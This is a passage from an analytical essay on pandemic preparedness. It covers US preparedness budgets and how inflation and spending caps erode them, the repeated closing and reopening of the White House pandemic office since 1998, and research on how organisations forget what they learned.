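Staged commitments reduce the cost of being wrong. Suppose the $1 billion response could begin with $100 million to prepare production, with the other $900 million due only if later evidence confirmed the threat. If that evidence were reliable and came in time, the first stage would be worth paying for whenever p exceeded about 0.5% (20p > 0.1 + 0.9p, in billions of dollars). That threshold would produce many more unneeded alarms, but each would cost a tenth as much. Staging works less well when waiting is dangerous. In 2009 a vaccine took four to six months to produce, and a government that delayed its order risked losing its place in the queue.

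Contracts can preserve some of that flexibility. Hine urged the UK to negotiate agreements that let it change the quantity later. Such agreements were possible even in 2009. Baxter's French president told the auditors that several countries had contracts reserving a share of the company's production capacity, with a minimum order at the start of a pandemic and further orders depending on severity.

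Officials can also say how likely they think the disaster is. Unlike "Up to 65,000 people could die," the statement "There is a one-in-ten chance that this will be severe, and we are buying vaccine in case it is" prepares people for the likely outcome, in which the vaccine goes unused. The road-salting experiment supports stating probabilities, though its participants had many chances to learn what the numbers meant, while the public has only one in a pandemic. The probabilities are also little better than guesses early in an outbreak. Officials would have to say so and revise them in public, which is why Hine wanted the government's scientific advisers to publish their forecasts regularly.

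WHO should rate a pandemic's severity separately from its spread. Fineberg's committee proposed that WHO cut its phases to as few as three (baseline, alert and pandemic) and measure severity in every flu epidemic, including ordinary ones, so that the method would be familiar when a pandemic came. With separate ratings, WHO could have announced in June 2009 that the virus was widespread and apparently mild in most people. It could also have lowered the severity rating as better data arrived, without appearing to retract the pandemic declaration.

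## How preparedness budgets shrink in quiet years

Budget pressure explains the loss of France's surgical masks better than alarm fatigue does. The United States is a good place to study this pressure, because Congress votes on most preparedness money every year and publishes figures at each stage.

### How the yearly vote works

An annual appropriation is money that a legislature must vote again every year. The American fiscal year starts on 1 October and takes its name from the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. The money goes through four stages:

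1. The president sends Congress a request with a figure for each programme. The request has no legal force.
2. The House and Senate appropriations committees each divide an overall total among twelve subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes a bill.
3. The two chambers negotiate a common text and the president signs it. The figure in that law is the enacted amount.
4. Federal agencies award the money to states, hospitals and other recipients.

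If Congress misses the October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily keeps spending at about the previous year's level. It can also pass emergency supplemental funding at any time of year.

Most federal money for health preparedness comes from the annual appropriations bill for labor, health and education. That bill is the largest of the twelve when benefits such as Medicaid are counted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Status of FY2026 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations*.

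### Why preparedness loses

Each appropriations subcommittee works within a fixed total, so more money for one programme means less for another. For fiscal 2027, the House total for the health bill was $189.3 billion, $5.6 billion less than the year before, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). The committee proposed ending the main grants for hospital preparedness, citing "funding constraints".

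Legal caps on spending can put more pressure on preparedness budgets. The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped regular spending for ten years but exempted emergency spending, which gave Congress a reason to delay spending until an emergency happened. Suppose that $100 million of preparedness would avert a $2 billion emergency that has a 10% chance of happening that year. Not preparing costs taxpayers $200 million on average, twice the cost of preparing. But the $100 million has to come out of another programme under the cap, while the $2 billion would not count against it, so a committee concerned only with staying under its cap has no reason to fund preparedness.

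Legislators are often right that emergency money will arrive, but it can arrive late. In February 2016, President Obama asked for about $1.9 billion to fight Zika, a virus that can cause birth defects. Congress provided $1.1 billion at the end of September. While it waited, the CDC took about $44 million from its preparedness grants to the states to help pay for the Zika response.

Preparedness also competes with programmes whose beneficiaries notice a cut, since the same bill pays for schools, job training and medical research. Hospital preparedness money goes mostly to organisations. In California, the recipients include the state health department, the emergency medical authority, health care associations and about 60 local bodies (Healthbeat, 2025). These organisations lobby for the money, but few patients know it exists. In its report on the fiscal 2027 bill, the House committee noted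 that prevention often happens "without public notice" and urged the CDC to publicise its successes.

Programmes with active beneficiaries can still lose money, however. The same House bill would cut $793 million from domestic HIV prevention, which has well-organised defenders. The bill would also add $100 million to three preparedness programmes that develop, buy or store drugs, vaccines and supplies. Companies sell those products to the government, which may help explain why these programmes fared better than other kinds of preparedness, although the committee had also named biodefence as a priority.

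### Two grant programmes since 2002

The CDC's Public Health Emergency Preparedness grants pay for laboratory testing, disease surveillance and staff in state and local health departments. The Hospital Preparedness Program, run by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), supports local coalitions of hospitals, ambulance services and health agencies. Each programme has 62 recipients, including every state.

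*Hospital Preparedness Program / Health Care Readiness and Recovery (HCRR)* (2026), from Trust for America's Health, gives an example of what the hospital money does. When 18 tornadoes hit central Oklahoma on a single day in April 2023, a coalition helped move all 79 residents out of a damaged nursing home without injury. Trust for America's Health campaigns for public health funding, so it has reason to choose successes.

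Congress spent heavily on both programmes after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. The table compares those early budgets, which were at or near their peak, with the latest enacted ones. It assumes that consumer prices have risen by roughly 80% since then.

| | Early budget | Early budget in 2026 prices | Fiscal 2026 | Change after inflation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
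| CDC preparedness grants | about $940 million (fiscal 2002) | about $1.7 billion | $735 million | about −57% |
| Hospital preparedness | about $515 million (fiscal 2003) | about $930 million | $307 million | about −67% |

The second row understates the fall because the $307 million is for a wider budget line that also supports regional disaster networks and the care of patients with diseases such as Ebola. The hospital awards alone came to $240 million in fiscal 2024, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog.

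Inflation caused much of this decline without a vote to cut funding. If Congress had frozen the CDC grants at $940 million, they would still have lost about 44% of their buying power. Inflation also eroded the CDC's core budget, which stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from fiscal 2011 to 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Consumer prices rose by about a fifth over that period, enough to cut a frozen budget's buying power by about a sixth.

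Some decline from the peak was reasonable. Health departments needed laboratory equipment and new systems at the start, and in the earlier model of readiness, maintaining a stock can cost less than building it. But start-up costs can explain only a drop in the first few years, not why Congress let inflation keep eroding the money for upkeep.

### The fiscal 2027 proposals

President Trump's request for fiscal 2027 would more than halve the CDC grants and end the hospital programme. The House Appropriations Committee approved quite different figures in a party-line vote on 9 June 2026. NACCHO, the association of local health officials, reports both sets of figures in *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026).

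| | Fiscal 2026 enacted | President's request | House bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDC preparedness grants | $735 million | $350 million | $750 million |
| Hospital preparedness line | $307 million | $0 | $70 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $1,000 million | $938 million | $1,060 million |
| Development of drugs and vaccines (BARDA) | $1,050 million | $654 million | $1,060 million |
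| Purchase of drugs and vaccines (Project BioShield) | $850 million | $725 million | $880 million |

The House's $70 million for hospitals excludes the formula grants, the part that goes to every state. A state could therefore have more vaccine available from the national reserve but less help organising the hospitals that would treat its patients.

The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft on 16 November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026) lists about $210 billion in regular funding for the whole bill. That is about $20 billion more than the House total, which makes the hospital grants easier to keep.

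Congress had not enacted a full-year appropriations law by 18 November. A stopgap was funding the government at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026).

### When Congress refuses a cut

A proposed cut is a poor guide to what Congress will enact. For fiscal 2026, the president asked for a 40% cut to the CDC's budget, but Congress cut it by about 0.15%, or $14.5 million on a budget of $9.2 billion, according to the physician Jeremy Faust (2026) in *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*.

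The two grant programmes survived as well. The request would have cut the CDC's preparedness grants by 52%, according to the Association of Schools and Programs of Public Health, but Congress gave them $735 million. The administration proposed to end the hospital programme, which it called "wasteful and unfocused" (Infection Control Today, 2025). Congress instead raised the programme's budget line by $2 million.

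This is good evidence against the idea that Congress cuts preparedness whenever it can. One likely reason is that the money reaches every state, so most members have something to lose from a cut. The stopgap also helps, because it keeps spending about the same until both chambers agree to change it. But it is better at protecting existing funding than at securing increases, and prices keep rising. The usual danger in a quiet year may therefore be a long freeze more than a large cut.

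### Masks and mobile hospitals

Supplies can run out even when the budget that pays for them survives. The Strategic National Stockpile is the federal reserve of drugs, vaccines and medical equipment. During the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, its managers sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter small particles from the air. Emergency supplemental funding in the mid-2000s had paid for much of the pandemic stock. The annual budgets that followed didn't include this extra money, and the government never replaced most of the masks.

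By early 2020 the stockpile had about 12 million usable N95s and 5 million more that had probably expired. Health officials estimated that the country might need up to 3.5 billion in a severe year-long pandemic.

With limited money, the managers favoured treatments for threats such as anthrax and smallpox because those treatments have almost no ordinary buyers, and they expected hospitals to get masks from commercial suppliers. Relying on suppliers is sensible when one region has an emergency, but in 2020 hospitals all over the world were ordering masks at once. Replacing the 85 million masks would have helped in the first weeks, but it would have met only about 2% of the estimated need, so the plan had been too small even before the stock ran down.

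California built its own reserve and then gave it up. In 2006, under Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, the state began spending more than $200 million on emergency medical capacity. The Los Angeles Times and the investigative newsroom Reveal reported in March 2020 that it bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals, 2,400 portable ventilators and 50 million N95s. Schwarzenegger's successor, Jerry Brown, faced a deficit of about $26 billion in 2011 and stopped paying for the reserve's upkeep, which saved $5.8 million a year.

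Upkeep of California's emergency equipment reserve cost about 3% of the purchase price each year, and cutting it closed about 0.02% of the state's deficit. Over the nine years before COVID-19, the state saved roughly $52 million. Not all of the equipment was lost, since the state gave ventilators to local hospitals and health agencies, but they got no money to maintain them. The deficit is only part of the explanation, because the state did not rebuild the reserve even after its finances recovered within a few years.

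### Decay that the budget doesn't show

Even a programme with a full budget may have nobody to run it. The Associated Press' *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (August 2026) described programmes that Congress still funded after the Trump administration had laid off their staff or put them on paid leave. The CDC's Alzheimer's programme had $41 million and its Office on Smoking and Health had $246 million, but neither had any staff. Democrats in Congress said this was illegal. These examples concern chronic disease, not preparedness, but they show that an enacted budget can be a poor measure of what a programme is able to do.

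The CDC's workforce fell by about 3,600 people, or 28%, between the end of fiscal 2024 and May 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). That implies a drop from about 12,900 to 9,300. Funding for fiscal 2026 was essentially flat, so on average each remaining employee had about 39% more money to manage.

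Late funding also does harm, because a health department can't safely hire an epidemiologist on a grant that may not come. Michelle Taylor, Baltimore's health commissioner, told Trust for America's Health that local officials no longer assume that money in a budget document will stay there. The Senate draft would require agencies to post their planned grants six months ahead and to report every month on continuing grants that are more than 14 days late.

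A proposed cut can slow work even if Congress later rejects it. Former health officials told Faust that in 2025 the CDC held back some job advertisements and calls for grant applications at centres the president wanted to close. In 2026 the agency issued them as usual, which suggests that the effect fades once staff stop expecting the cuts to pass.

An agency's priorities can change without any change in its budget. In early 2026, staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the main federal funder of infectious-disease research, were told to delete "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's website. CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* attributes this to emails obtained by *Nature*. About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget supported research on emerging diseases and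 related threats.

Staff told *Nature* that they expected the institute to give the subject lower priority in a reorganisation, although the instruction to delete words does not itself cancel research and is weak evidence of where the money will go. The institute's leaders had already written that they would concentrate on the infectious diseases that Americans "currently face". That is a defensible aim for a research institute, but it excludes diseases that Americans may face later.

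### Whether more money buys readiness

Budgets can understate readiness as well as overstate it, and the government has little information to tell which is happening. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes both the CDC and ASPR, has defined 15 capabilities for public health agencies and four for health care, such as large-scale testing for a new pathogen. GAO found that the department does not collect data on whether states can meet them.

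The agencies that run the CDC and hospital preparedness grants collect data on the tasks recipients complete. Over five years, recipients of the CDC grants must complete 34 activities and recipients of the hospital grants 29, including plans, training and exercises. A state can hold every exercise and still be unable to test enough people in an outbreak. Until 2024, recipients also had to assess their own capabilities each year, but the agencies dropped the requirement to reduce paperwork. CDC officials told GAO that such information is hard to standardise because places face different threats. Yet FEMA collects similar information every year from recipients of its own preparedness grants.

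Some improvements might cost very little. The CDC and ASPR managed the two programmes jointly from 2012 to 2018, with shared site visits and many joint exercises. They have since managed them separately, and officials in six of the eight places that GAO studied said better coordination of the required activities would help. Eight places can't represent the whole country, but the complaint is plausible, since an epidemic fills hospitals and health department laboratories at the same time.

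The department accepted GAO's recommendations, including one to measure capabilities. Without those measurements, no one can tell how much readiness was lost when the real value of the CDC grants fell 57%. The loss could be smaller than 57% if the early money bought equipment that lasted, or larger if the cuts made health departments lose staff they could not replace.

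## The White House pandemic office, opened and closed repeatedly

Since 1998, four presidents have set up a White House office for epidemics and biological attacks, and each time the next president's administration closed, merged or emptied it. A president can usually close such an office without asking Congress. The office also gives out no money, unlike the preparedness grants, which Congress has protected partly because the money reaches every state.

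These offices are small and have no vaccines or hospitals of their own. Their main job is to coordinate other agencies. Just Security's *Lessons Ignored* gives an example from 2014, when a few people with Ebola had reached the United States. There was no clear federal policy on screening travellers, so several governors imposed quarantines on health workers returning from West Africa. The confusion ended with a policy that sent everyone arriving from the affected countries through five airports and had local health departments monitor them for 21 days. Someone had to divide the work among the aviation regulator, border officers, the CDC, the health and homeland security departments, and state and local officials.

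Most of the offices were part of the National Security Council (NSC) staff. The NSC advises the president on security and foreign policy. Its staff are mainly officials on loan from other departments, and they work in directorates, each led by a senior director.

| Office | Began | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton's health security post on the NSC staff | August 1998 | The Bush administration ended it in early 2001 |
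| Bush's biodefense directorate | By November 2002 | The Obama administration dropped it in 2009 |
| Obama's NSC directorate for global health security and biodefense | Autumn 2016 | The Trump administration broke it up in May 2018 |
| Biden's revival of that directorate | 2021 | Its successor had no staff by the end of July 2025 |
| Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy | July 2023 | It had no staff by the end of June 2025, and got one official in July 2026 |

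### Clinton, Bush and Obama

Kenneth Bernard, a doctor and former CDC epidemiologist, served on President Clinton's NSC staff from August 1998 to January 2001, according to his Defense Science Board biography. The Bush administration then eliminated the job, according to PBS NewsHour's *Why U.S. national security community has never prioritized public health until now*. The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters came later that year. Bernard went to the health department to create the post of security adviser, and in November 2002 he became senior director for biodefense on the Homeland Security Council, the domestic counterpart of the NSC.

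Bernard was back in much the same work about 22 months after his first job ended. He told Government Executive, in *Kenneth W. Bernard* (2004), that his time with Clinton had taught him how to steer policy across agencies, and that this is hard to learn except on the job. The Bush administration regained that experience only because it could rehire him.

President Obama merged the two councils' staffs soon after he took office in 2009. The merger eliminated the biodefense directorate, according to Kaniewski, a former homeland security aide to Bush. The H1N1 pandemic began that year, but the White House did not create another permanent directorate until after Ebola. Roll Call's *White House preparedness for pandemic threat has faltered across four presidencies* (2020) notes that the closures under Bush and Obama are less well known than the one in 2018. One likely reason is that H1N1 did less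 harm than experts had feared, so few people looked for someone to blame.

Sources disagree about when Obama's directorate began. CSIS's *Health Security Downgraded at the White House*, a 2018 commentary from a Washington research institute, gives autumn 2016, the most specific date available. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense Dissolved* gives 2014, but in October of that year Obama created a temporary job coordinating the Ebola response, which he gave to the political adviser Ron Klain (Miller, 2014, *Obama appoints Ron Klain as Ebola czar*). Klain later wrote that Obama set up the permanent team after the defeat of Ebola in West Africa in 2015, by which time Klain had left. His account rules out 2014 and is consistent with autumn 2016.

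The White House was slow to act on the lesson of Ebola. The directorate opened about two years after American alarm over the disease had peaked, and only a few months before the president who created it left office.

### May 2018

The directorate survived the change of president intact, as its first leader, Beth Cameron, wrote in The Washington Post (*I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it*, 2020). Tim Ziemer, a retired rear admiral, was its senior director under President Trump. For a year, health security looked like one of the few areas where Trump would continue Obama's policy, according to the Center for Global Development, a research group. In 2017 the administration reaffirmed its support for the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to help countries detect and contain outbreaks.

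John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018 and began to cut and reorganise the NSC staff. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, who had called for a biodefense strategy, left the day after Bolton arrived. Ziemer, the head of global health security, had his last day on Tuesday 8 May, the day the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak. KFF's *Elimination Of NSC Global Health Security Office*, which summarises a Washington Post report, and Williams's *Head of Global Health Security Ousted from White House* both give that date. Klain's claim that Bolton dismantled the unit on his first day is therefore about a month too early.

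The overlap with the outbreak was almost certainly a coincidence, since Bolton had already announced that he would streamline the staff. Nobody replaced Ziemer after he left. An NSC spokesperson said that he departed "on the warmest of terms", while other reports said he was pushed out.

Most of Ziemer's team stayed at the White House. Two members joined the unit for weapons of mass destruction, and a third official's position moved to the unit for international organisations, according to the Press Herald. Andrea Hall ran the weapons unit. An NSC spokesperson told HuffPost that Hall led the White House response to the new Ebola outbreak with Luciana Borio, a member of Ziemer's old team who handled medical and biodefense preparedness. The Center for Global Development reproduced the HuffPost article.

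CSIS thought the decision was made because memories of Ebola had faded, Bolton was consolidating power, and the administration wanted to reject part of Obama's legacy. It may be right, but a simpler explanation could account for many of the same facts. The NSC staff had quadrupled since the Clinton years to nearly 400 people, and critics in both parties thought it too large. An adviser who wanted fewer directorates would have found a young one with few defenders easy to merge. The administration was also not cutting everything to do with outbreaks. CSIS itself noted that Trump's fiscal 2019 budget added $51 million for the Global Health Security Agenda as the emergency Ebola money ran down.

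### Merger or closure?

The argument became bitter in March 2020, when COVID-19 had reached the United States and an election was eight months away. Tim Morrison, who took over the combined directorate in July 2018, gave the fullest defence in *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office* (Morrison, 2020). He says that the NSC merged three overlapping directorates: one for arms control and nonproliferation, one for terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and one for global health and biodefense. He argues that putting related experts together made the combined directorate stronger, and that later cuts to the NSC staff spared those working on biodefense.

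He also points to the merged team's work. It drafted the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy, which CSIS had described that May as nine months overdue. It worked on a presidential memorandum to carry out the strategy and an executive order to modernise flu vaccines, and it coordinated the American response to Ebola in Congo. Morrison told Lucas (2020), in *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office*, that the merger had removed layers from the chain of command and that no staff member had lost a position. Ziemer had lost his, but the claim may well be true of the people who worked under him.

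Cameron accepted that biological experts remained in the White House but objected to how they were led. After Ziemer left, no senior official worked solely on global health security, and it was unclear who would take charge in a pandemic. Just Security adds that the old directorate had combined domestic and international preparedness, and that the reorganisation scattered its staff among units with other priorities.

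Neither account fully matches the reported staff moves. Morrison describes three directorates merging into one, but at least one health position went to a different unit. Just Security describes the remaining experts as scattered, but two of them went to the same unit, which then led the Ebola response. The Washington Post's fact-checking column did not take a side, saying that neither account was entirely incorrect.

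How much senior attention epidemics kept matters more than whether the directorate was "closed" or "merged", which is largely a question of words. If a senior director divided time equally among three subjects, the number of epidemic experts could stay the same, but they would have a third of a senior director's time instead of all of it. Even a third is optimistic, because arms control produces urgent business when there are no epidemics. On the day Ziemer left, for example, Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the nuclear agreement with Iran.

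Morrison's list of achievements is good evidence that the work continued, but weaker evidence that the team was ready for a pandemic at home. Just Security argues that the Congo outbreak posed no real threat inside the United States, and that many experts criticised the American response even so. Morrison also distinguished that outbreak from COVID-19 when he spoke to Lucas, though for a different purpose. He said Congo had a vaccine and a cooperative government, whereas there was at first no vaccine for COVID-19 and China hindered the response. If so, success in Congo is little guide to how the merged directorate would handle a harder outbreak.

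Some of the criticism came before anyone outside China could have known about COVID-19. CSIS warned in May 2018 that it was unclear who would be in charge of a dangerous outbreak. In November 2019, a CSIS study recommended that the government restore the directorate under a senior leader.

### Did it affect the response to COVID-19?

Cameron argued that eliminating the office had contributed to a sluggish response at home, and that the lack of a clear structure led by the White House had cost valuable time. Lost time can matter enormously at the start of an epidemic. If infections double every three days, waiting d days before acting multiplies the number of infected people by

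2^(d/3)

A two-day delay would make the outbreak about 1.6 times as large when the response began, and a week's delay would make it about five times as large. So even a small gain in speed could have been worth far more than a few officials' salaries. But nobody knows how many days, if any, a separate directorate would have saved. To estimate that, somebody would have to search the records from January and February 2020 for decisions that waited because no one had the authority or the time to settle them, and judge whether a senior director could have settled them sooner.

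The administration eventually set up a coronavirus task force under Vice President Mike Pence, which suggests that it needed more coordination than the existing staff provided. The old directorate might not have been enough either, since Obama had the whole NSC staff in 2014 and still appointed a special coordinator for Ebola.

Some of the failures of 2020 clearly had other causes. The stockpile's mask shortage dated back to the H1N1 pandemic and persisted throughout the roughly 20 months that Obama's directorate was open. Coordination was slow in France as well as the United States, though France had a quite different system.

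James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, told Lucas that the NSC would have had only a minor role anyway, because the health department leads the response to a pandemic. This understates the NSC's role, since the 2014 dispute over travellers needed someone above the level of a single department. But his point is partly fair, because a coordinating office can speed up only what the agencies are able to do.

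Such an office also needs a president who will listen to it. Obama's staff left a playbook for epidemics, and the new administration was briefed on it during its first year, when the directorate was still open. According to Politico, as quoted in SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), the playbook was then "thrown onto a shelf".

The reorganisation probably made a fast response somewhat harder, because it left no senior official whose only job was to notice the danger and press for action. The evidence does not support blaming it for any particular share of the deaths.

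### An office required by law

President Biden revived the NSC directorate in 2021. Congress then passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022, which required the White House to have an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR). Earlier offices had existed only at the president's discretion. Biden's administration launched OPPR on 21 July 2023 and gave it the duties of the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox, according to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023). OPPR's director, the retired Air Force general Paul Friedrichs, also led the revived NSC directorate, HSToday noted.

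Accounts of the office's size differ. Nikki Romanik, its former deputy director, wrote in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* that it grew to more than 20 experts. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* puts the peak at 15 employees in 2024. Perhaps only one of them counted people on loan from other agencies. Former officials quoted in *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, said as many as 30 people across the whole White House worked on biological security at the end of Biden's term.

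Romanik credits the office with leading the domestic response to bird flu, Marburg virus and a new strain of mpox. It also mapped the government's spending on drugs, vaccines and tests for emergencies, to find out what the country had and lacked. She helped run the office, so her account is not neutral, but the mapping is a good example of useful work that no single agency would naturally do.

Only six of its staff remained when Trump returned to office in January 2025. On either estimate of its peak size, more than half had left by then, which suggests that many were Biden's appointees or on temporary loan. All six had left by the end of June.

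News outlets reported in February 2025 that Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, would direct the office, and NOTUS still describes him as its appointed head. Romanik says he was never appointed to that job and was instead the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response. Her version is more convincing, because she knew the office and set out to correct the earlier reports. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* (2025) reported that Parker resigned in July 2025. After he left, both the office and the NSC directorate were empty.

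For the next year the White House relied on a changing handful of people for biosecurity. Former officials told the Washington Post that the group included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time employee of the research organisation RAND, two CIA staff members with little expertise in the field, and an Air Force doctor. At times nobody worked only on biosecurity.

The evidence of harm is clearer for this period than for 2018 because some of the work had deadlines. In 2025 Trump ordered new guidelines on "gain-of-function" research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. The deadlines ranged from 90 to 180 days, but the guidelines were still unfinished in July 2026. A former official told NOTUS that the people responsible for them kept changing. The administration released a policy on the subject by mid-August. It had also promised that a revised rule on screening the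 customers of companies that sell genetic material would appear by August 2025. A year later it still had not, even though officials increasingly feared that AI could help people create deadly pathogens.

Staffing may not be the whole reason. The White House said it was strengthening an inadequate Biden-era policy, which could take time however many people worked on it. It did not answer the Post's questions about staff.

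### Ebola again, and one new official

Ebola was spreading quickly in Congo by the summer of 2026, and the White House added staff. In early July it appointed Sara Brenner to lead the pandemic office. Brenner, a doctor and former deputy head of the Food and Drug Administration, was on loan from the health department. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse. Brenner was the pandemic office's only employee, though headlines later that month reported two by counting Idowu, an NSC employee.

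Former officials told NOTUS that both were experienced and well suited to the work, but that two people could not do it all. A White House spokesperson replied that the national security, homeland security and domestic policy councils were handling pandemic preparedness together.

There is a reasonable case for that arrangement. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) points out that administrations have organised this work in different ways since the influenza pandemic of 1918, so a reorganisation does not by itself indicate decline. A separate pandemic office had also split pandemics from the other biodefense work that the NSC already handled. But the article also says that the staff cuts left too few officials to respond to biological threats, and it urges the White House to hire before the next crisis. Staff numbers are probably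 a better measure of the office's health than its place on an organisation chart.

KFF's tracker *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as director on 10 November and showed the post of global health security coordinator as vacant. On 30 November the administration named her acting commissioner of the FDA. ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) mentions neither the pandemic office nor a successor there. Her new appointment is unlikely to be brief. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that acting heads can typically serve about seven months and that some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent chief for the rest of Trump's term. If she has given up the pandemic post, or has little time left for it, the office has lost its only known employee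 after five months.

### Why presidents keep closing it

A president can close a directorate with little political risk. Congress doesn't have to vote on it, and staff on loan can return to their departments, so there may be no layoffs to defend. The office hands out no grants and buys no equipment, so no state, hospital or company loses money. Former officials and health security experts are the most likely to object, and a new administration can easily dismiss their objections as partisan if the office operated under a president of the other party.

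Since 1998, the presidency has changed hands five times, each time to the other party. Four of the five new administrations closed, merged or emptied the office within a year and a half. The exception was Biden's, which took over in the middle of a pandemic. Five cases is a small sample, and without a handover within the same party, it can't show whether presidents would keep an office they inherited from an ally.

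Each revival of the office followed an outbreak or an attack: the anthrax letters, Ebola in 2014, COVID-19, and Ebola again in 2026. New presidents reorganise the White House for many reasons, and some of the closures may have had little to do with health. But if reorganisation were the only cause, a new president would probably have expanded the office in a quiet period at some point, and none has. Bernard, whose job was eliminated under one party and whose old directorate was eliminated under the other, agreed when PBS asked him whether this was a bipartisan blind spot. On this view, security officials tend not to think of disease as their business until it becomes an emergency.

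A president who closes the office will also usually avoid the consequences, because a severe pandemic is unlikely to start while it is closed. Ziemer's old directorate was gone for about 32 months before Biden revived it. At a rate of 20% per decade, the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 starting in a gap of that length is only about 6%. Trump did face the consequences in 2020, but his second administration still let the office empty.

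A law was supposed to change this, and it did keep OPPR in existence on paper through a year with no staff. The White House could therefore restart the office in July 2026 by appointing one person, without designing a new body or asking Congress for permission. But the law did not secure enough people to do the work, and the administration left the office empty for that year even though Romanik calls keeping it running a legal obligation. A statute had earlier helped the national earthquake programme last for decades, but that programme paid for work in several agencies and had the support of a profession. OPPR sits inside the president's office, where staffing depends heavily on what the president wants.

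## How organisations lose what they learned

Reopening a closed office takes far less time than replacing the people who knew how to run it. The Bush White House rehired Kenneth Bernard, but an organisation that can't bring back its experienced staff has to learn the work again, sometimes during the next emergency.

Much of what an organisation knows is in people's heads. An epidemiologist who has traced contacts in an outbreak knows which questions make people stop talking, and seldom writes that down. The organisation loses such knowledge when people resign or retire, and those who stay gradually forget what they don't use. Documents last longer, but they help only if somebody can find them and wants to use them. Routines, such as who phones whom when a laboratory reports an odd result, exist only while people follow them, so a reorganisation can destroy them even if nobody leaves. A reorganisation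 can also break up the contacts between agencies that make a response quick.

### Measuring the loss

Economists who study organisational forgetting usually treat experience as a stock:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is an organisation's experience in month t, measured in units of output such as ships built; q(t) is that month's new output; and λ is the share of old experience that still counts a month later. The equation has the same form as the earlier model of readiness, with practice in place of money. If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing, and K is its total output to date.

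Nobody can observe λ directly, so researchers estimate it by finding the value that best fits records of how much labour each ship took. If last month's output predicts productivity much better than output from a year ago, λ must be well below 1.

The best-known estimates of how quickly organisations forget concern Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded that knowledge gained through production fades rapidly. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records in the National Archives and found much slower forgetting, possibly none. With this richer data, Thompson could account for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship needs more labour for a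 while, which can look like forgetting.

In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the blogger kingcnut quotes figures from a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo. These give a monthly loss of experience of 15% to 25% for the 1990 estimates and 3% to 6% for Thompson's. If λ is the share of experience kept each month, the share left after 12 idle months is λ¹². The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that each doubling of experience cuts the labour per ship by 20%.

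| Estimate | Loss per month | Experience left after an idle year | Labour per ship on restarting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argote and colleagues, fastest | 25% | 3% | 3.0 times as much |
| Argote and colleagues, slowest | 15% | 14% | 1.9 times |
| Thompson, fastest | 6% | 48% | 1.3 times |
| Thompson, slowest | 3% | 69% | 1.1 times |
| Thompson, if there was no forgetting | 0% | 100% | Unchanged |

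Hidalgo's summary, that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, holds only at the 6% monthly rate. At 3%, losing half would take nearly two years.

The older estimates imply that a team that stops practising for a year has to start almost from scratch. Thompson's estimates, which are more convincing because they rest on better data, imply that it can recover from a one-year pause fairly easily. But even a loss of 3% a month would leave less than 3% of the original experience after ten years. The shipyards studied were building ships through a war, so any figure for an idle year is an extrapolation, and a figure for ten idle years is close to a guess.

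Research on aircraft factories also suggests that the early estimates were too high. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski on two airliners, the MD-80 and the Lockheed L-1011. Costs rose slightly around strikes and then quickly returned to normal. The researchers found that shortages of parts and labour could explain much of what others had put down to forgetting. Two of them had worked on MD-80 costs at McDonnell Douglas, so they knew what had gone wrong on the production line.

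Their result is only partly reassuring for preparedness. During the strikes, supervisors and managers kept working and took the strikers' places on the line, so the people who knew the whole process continued to use that knowledge. When a government closes an office or lays off a team, it usually loses the people with that kind of knowledge too.

### People who leave and skills that fade

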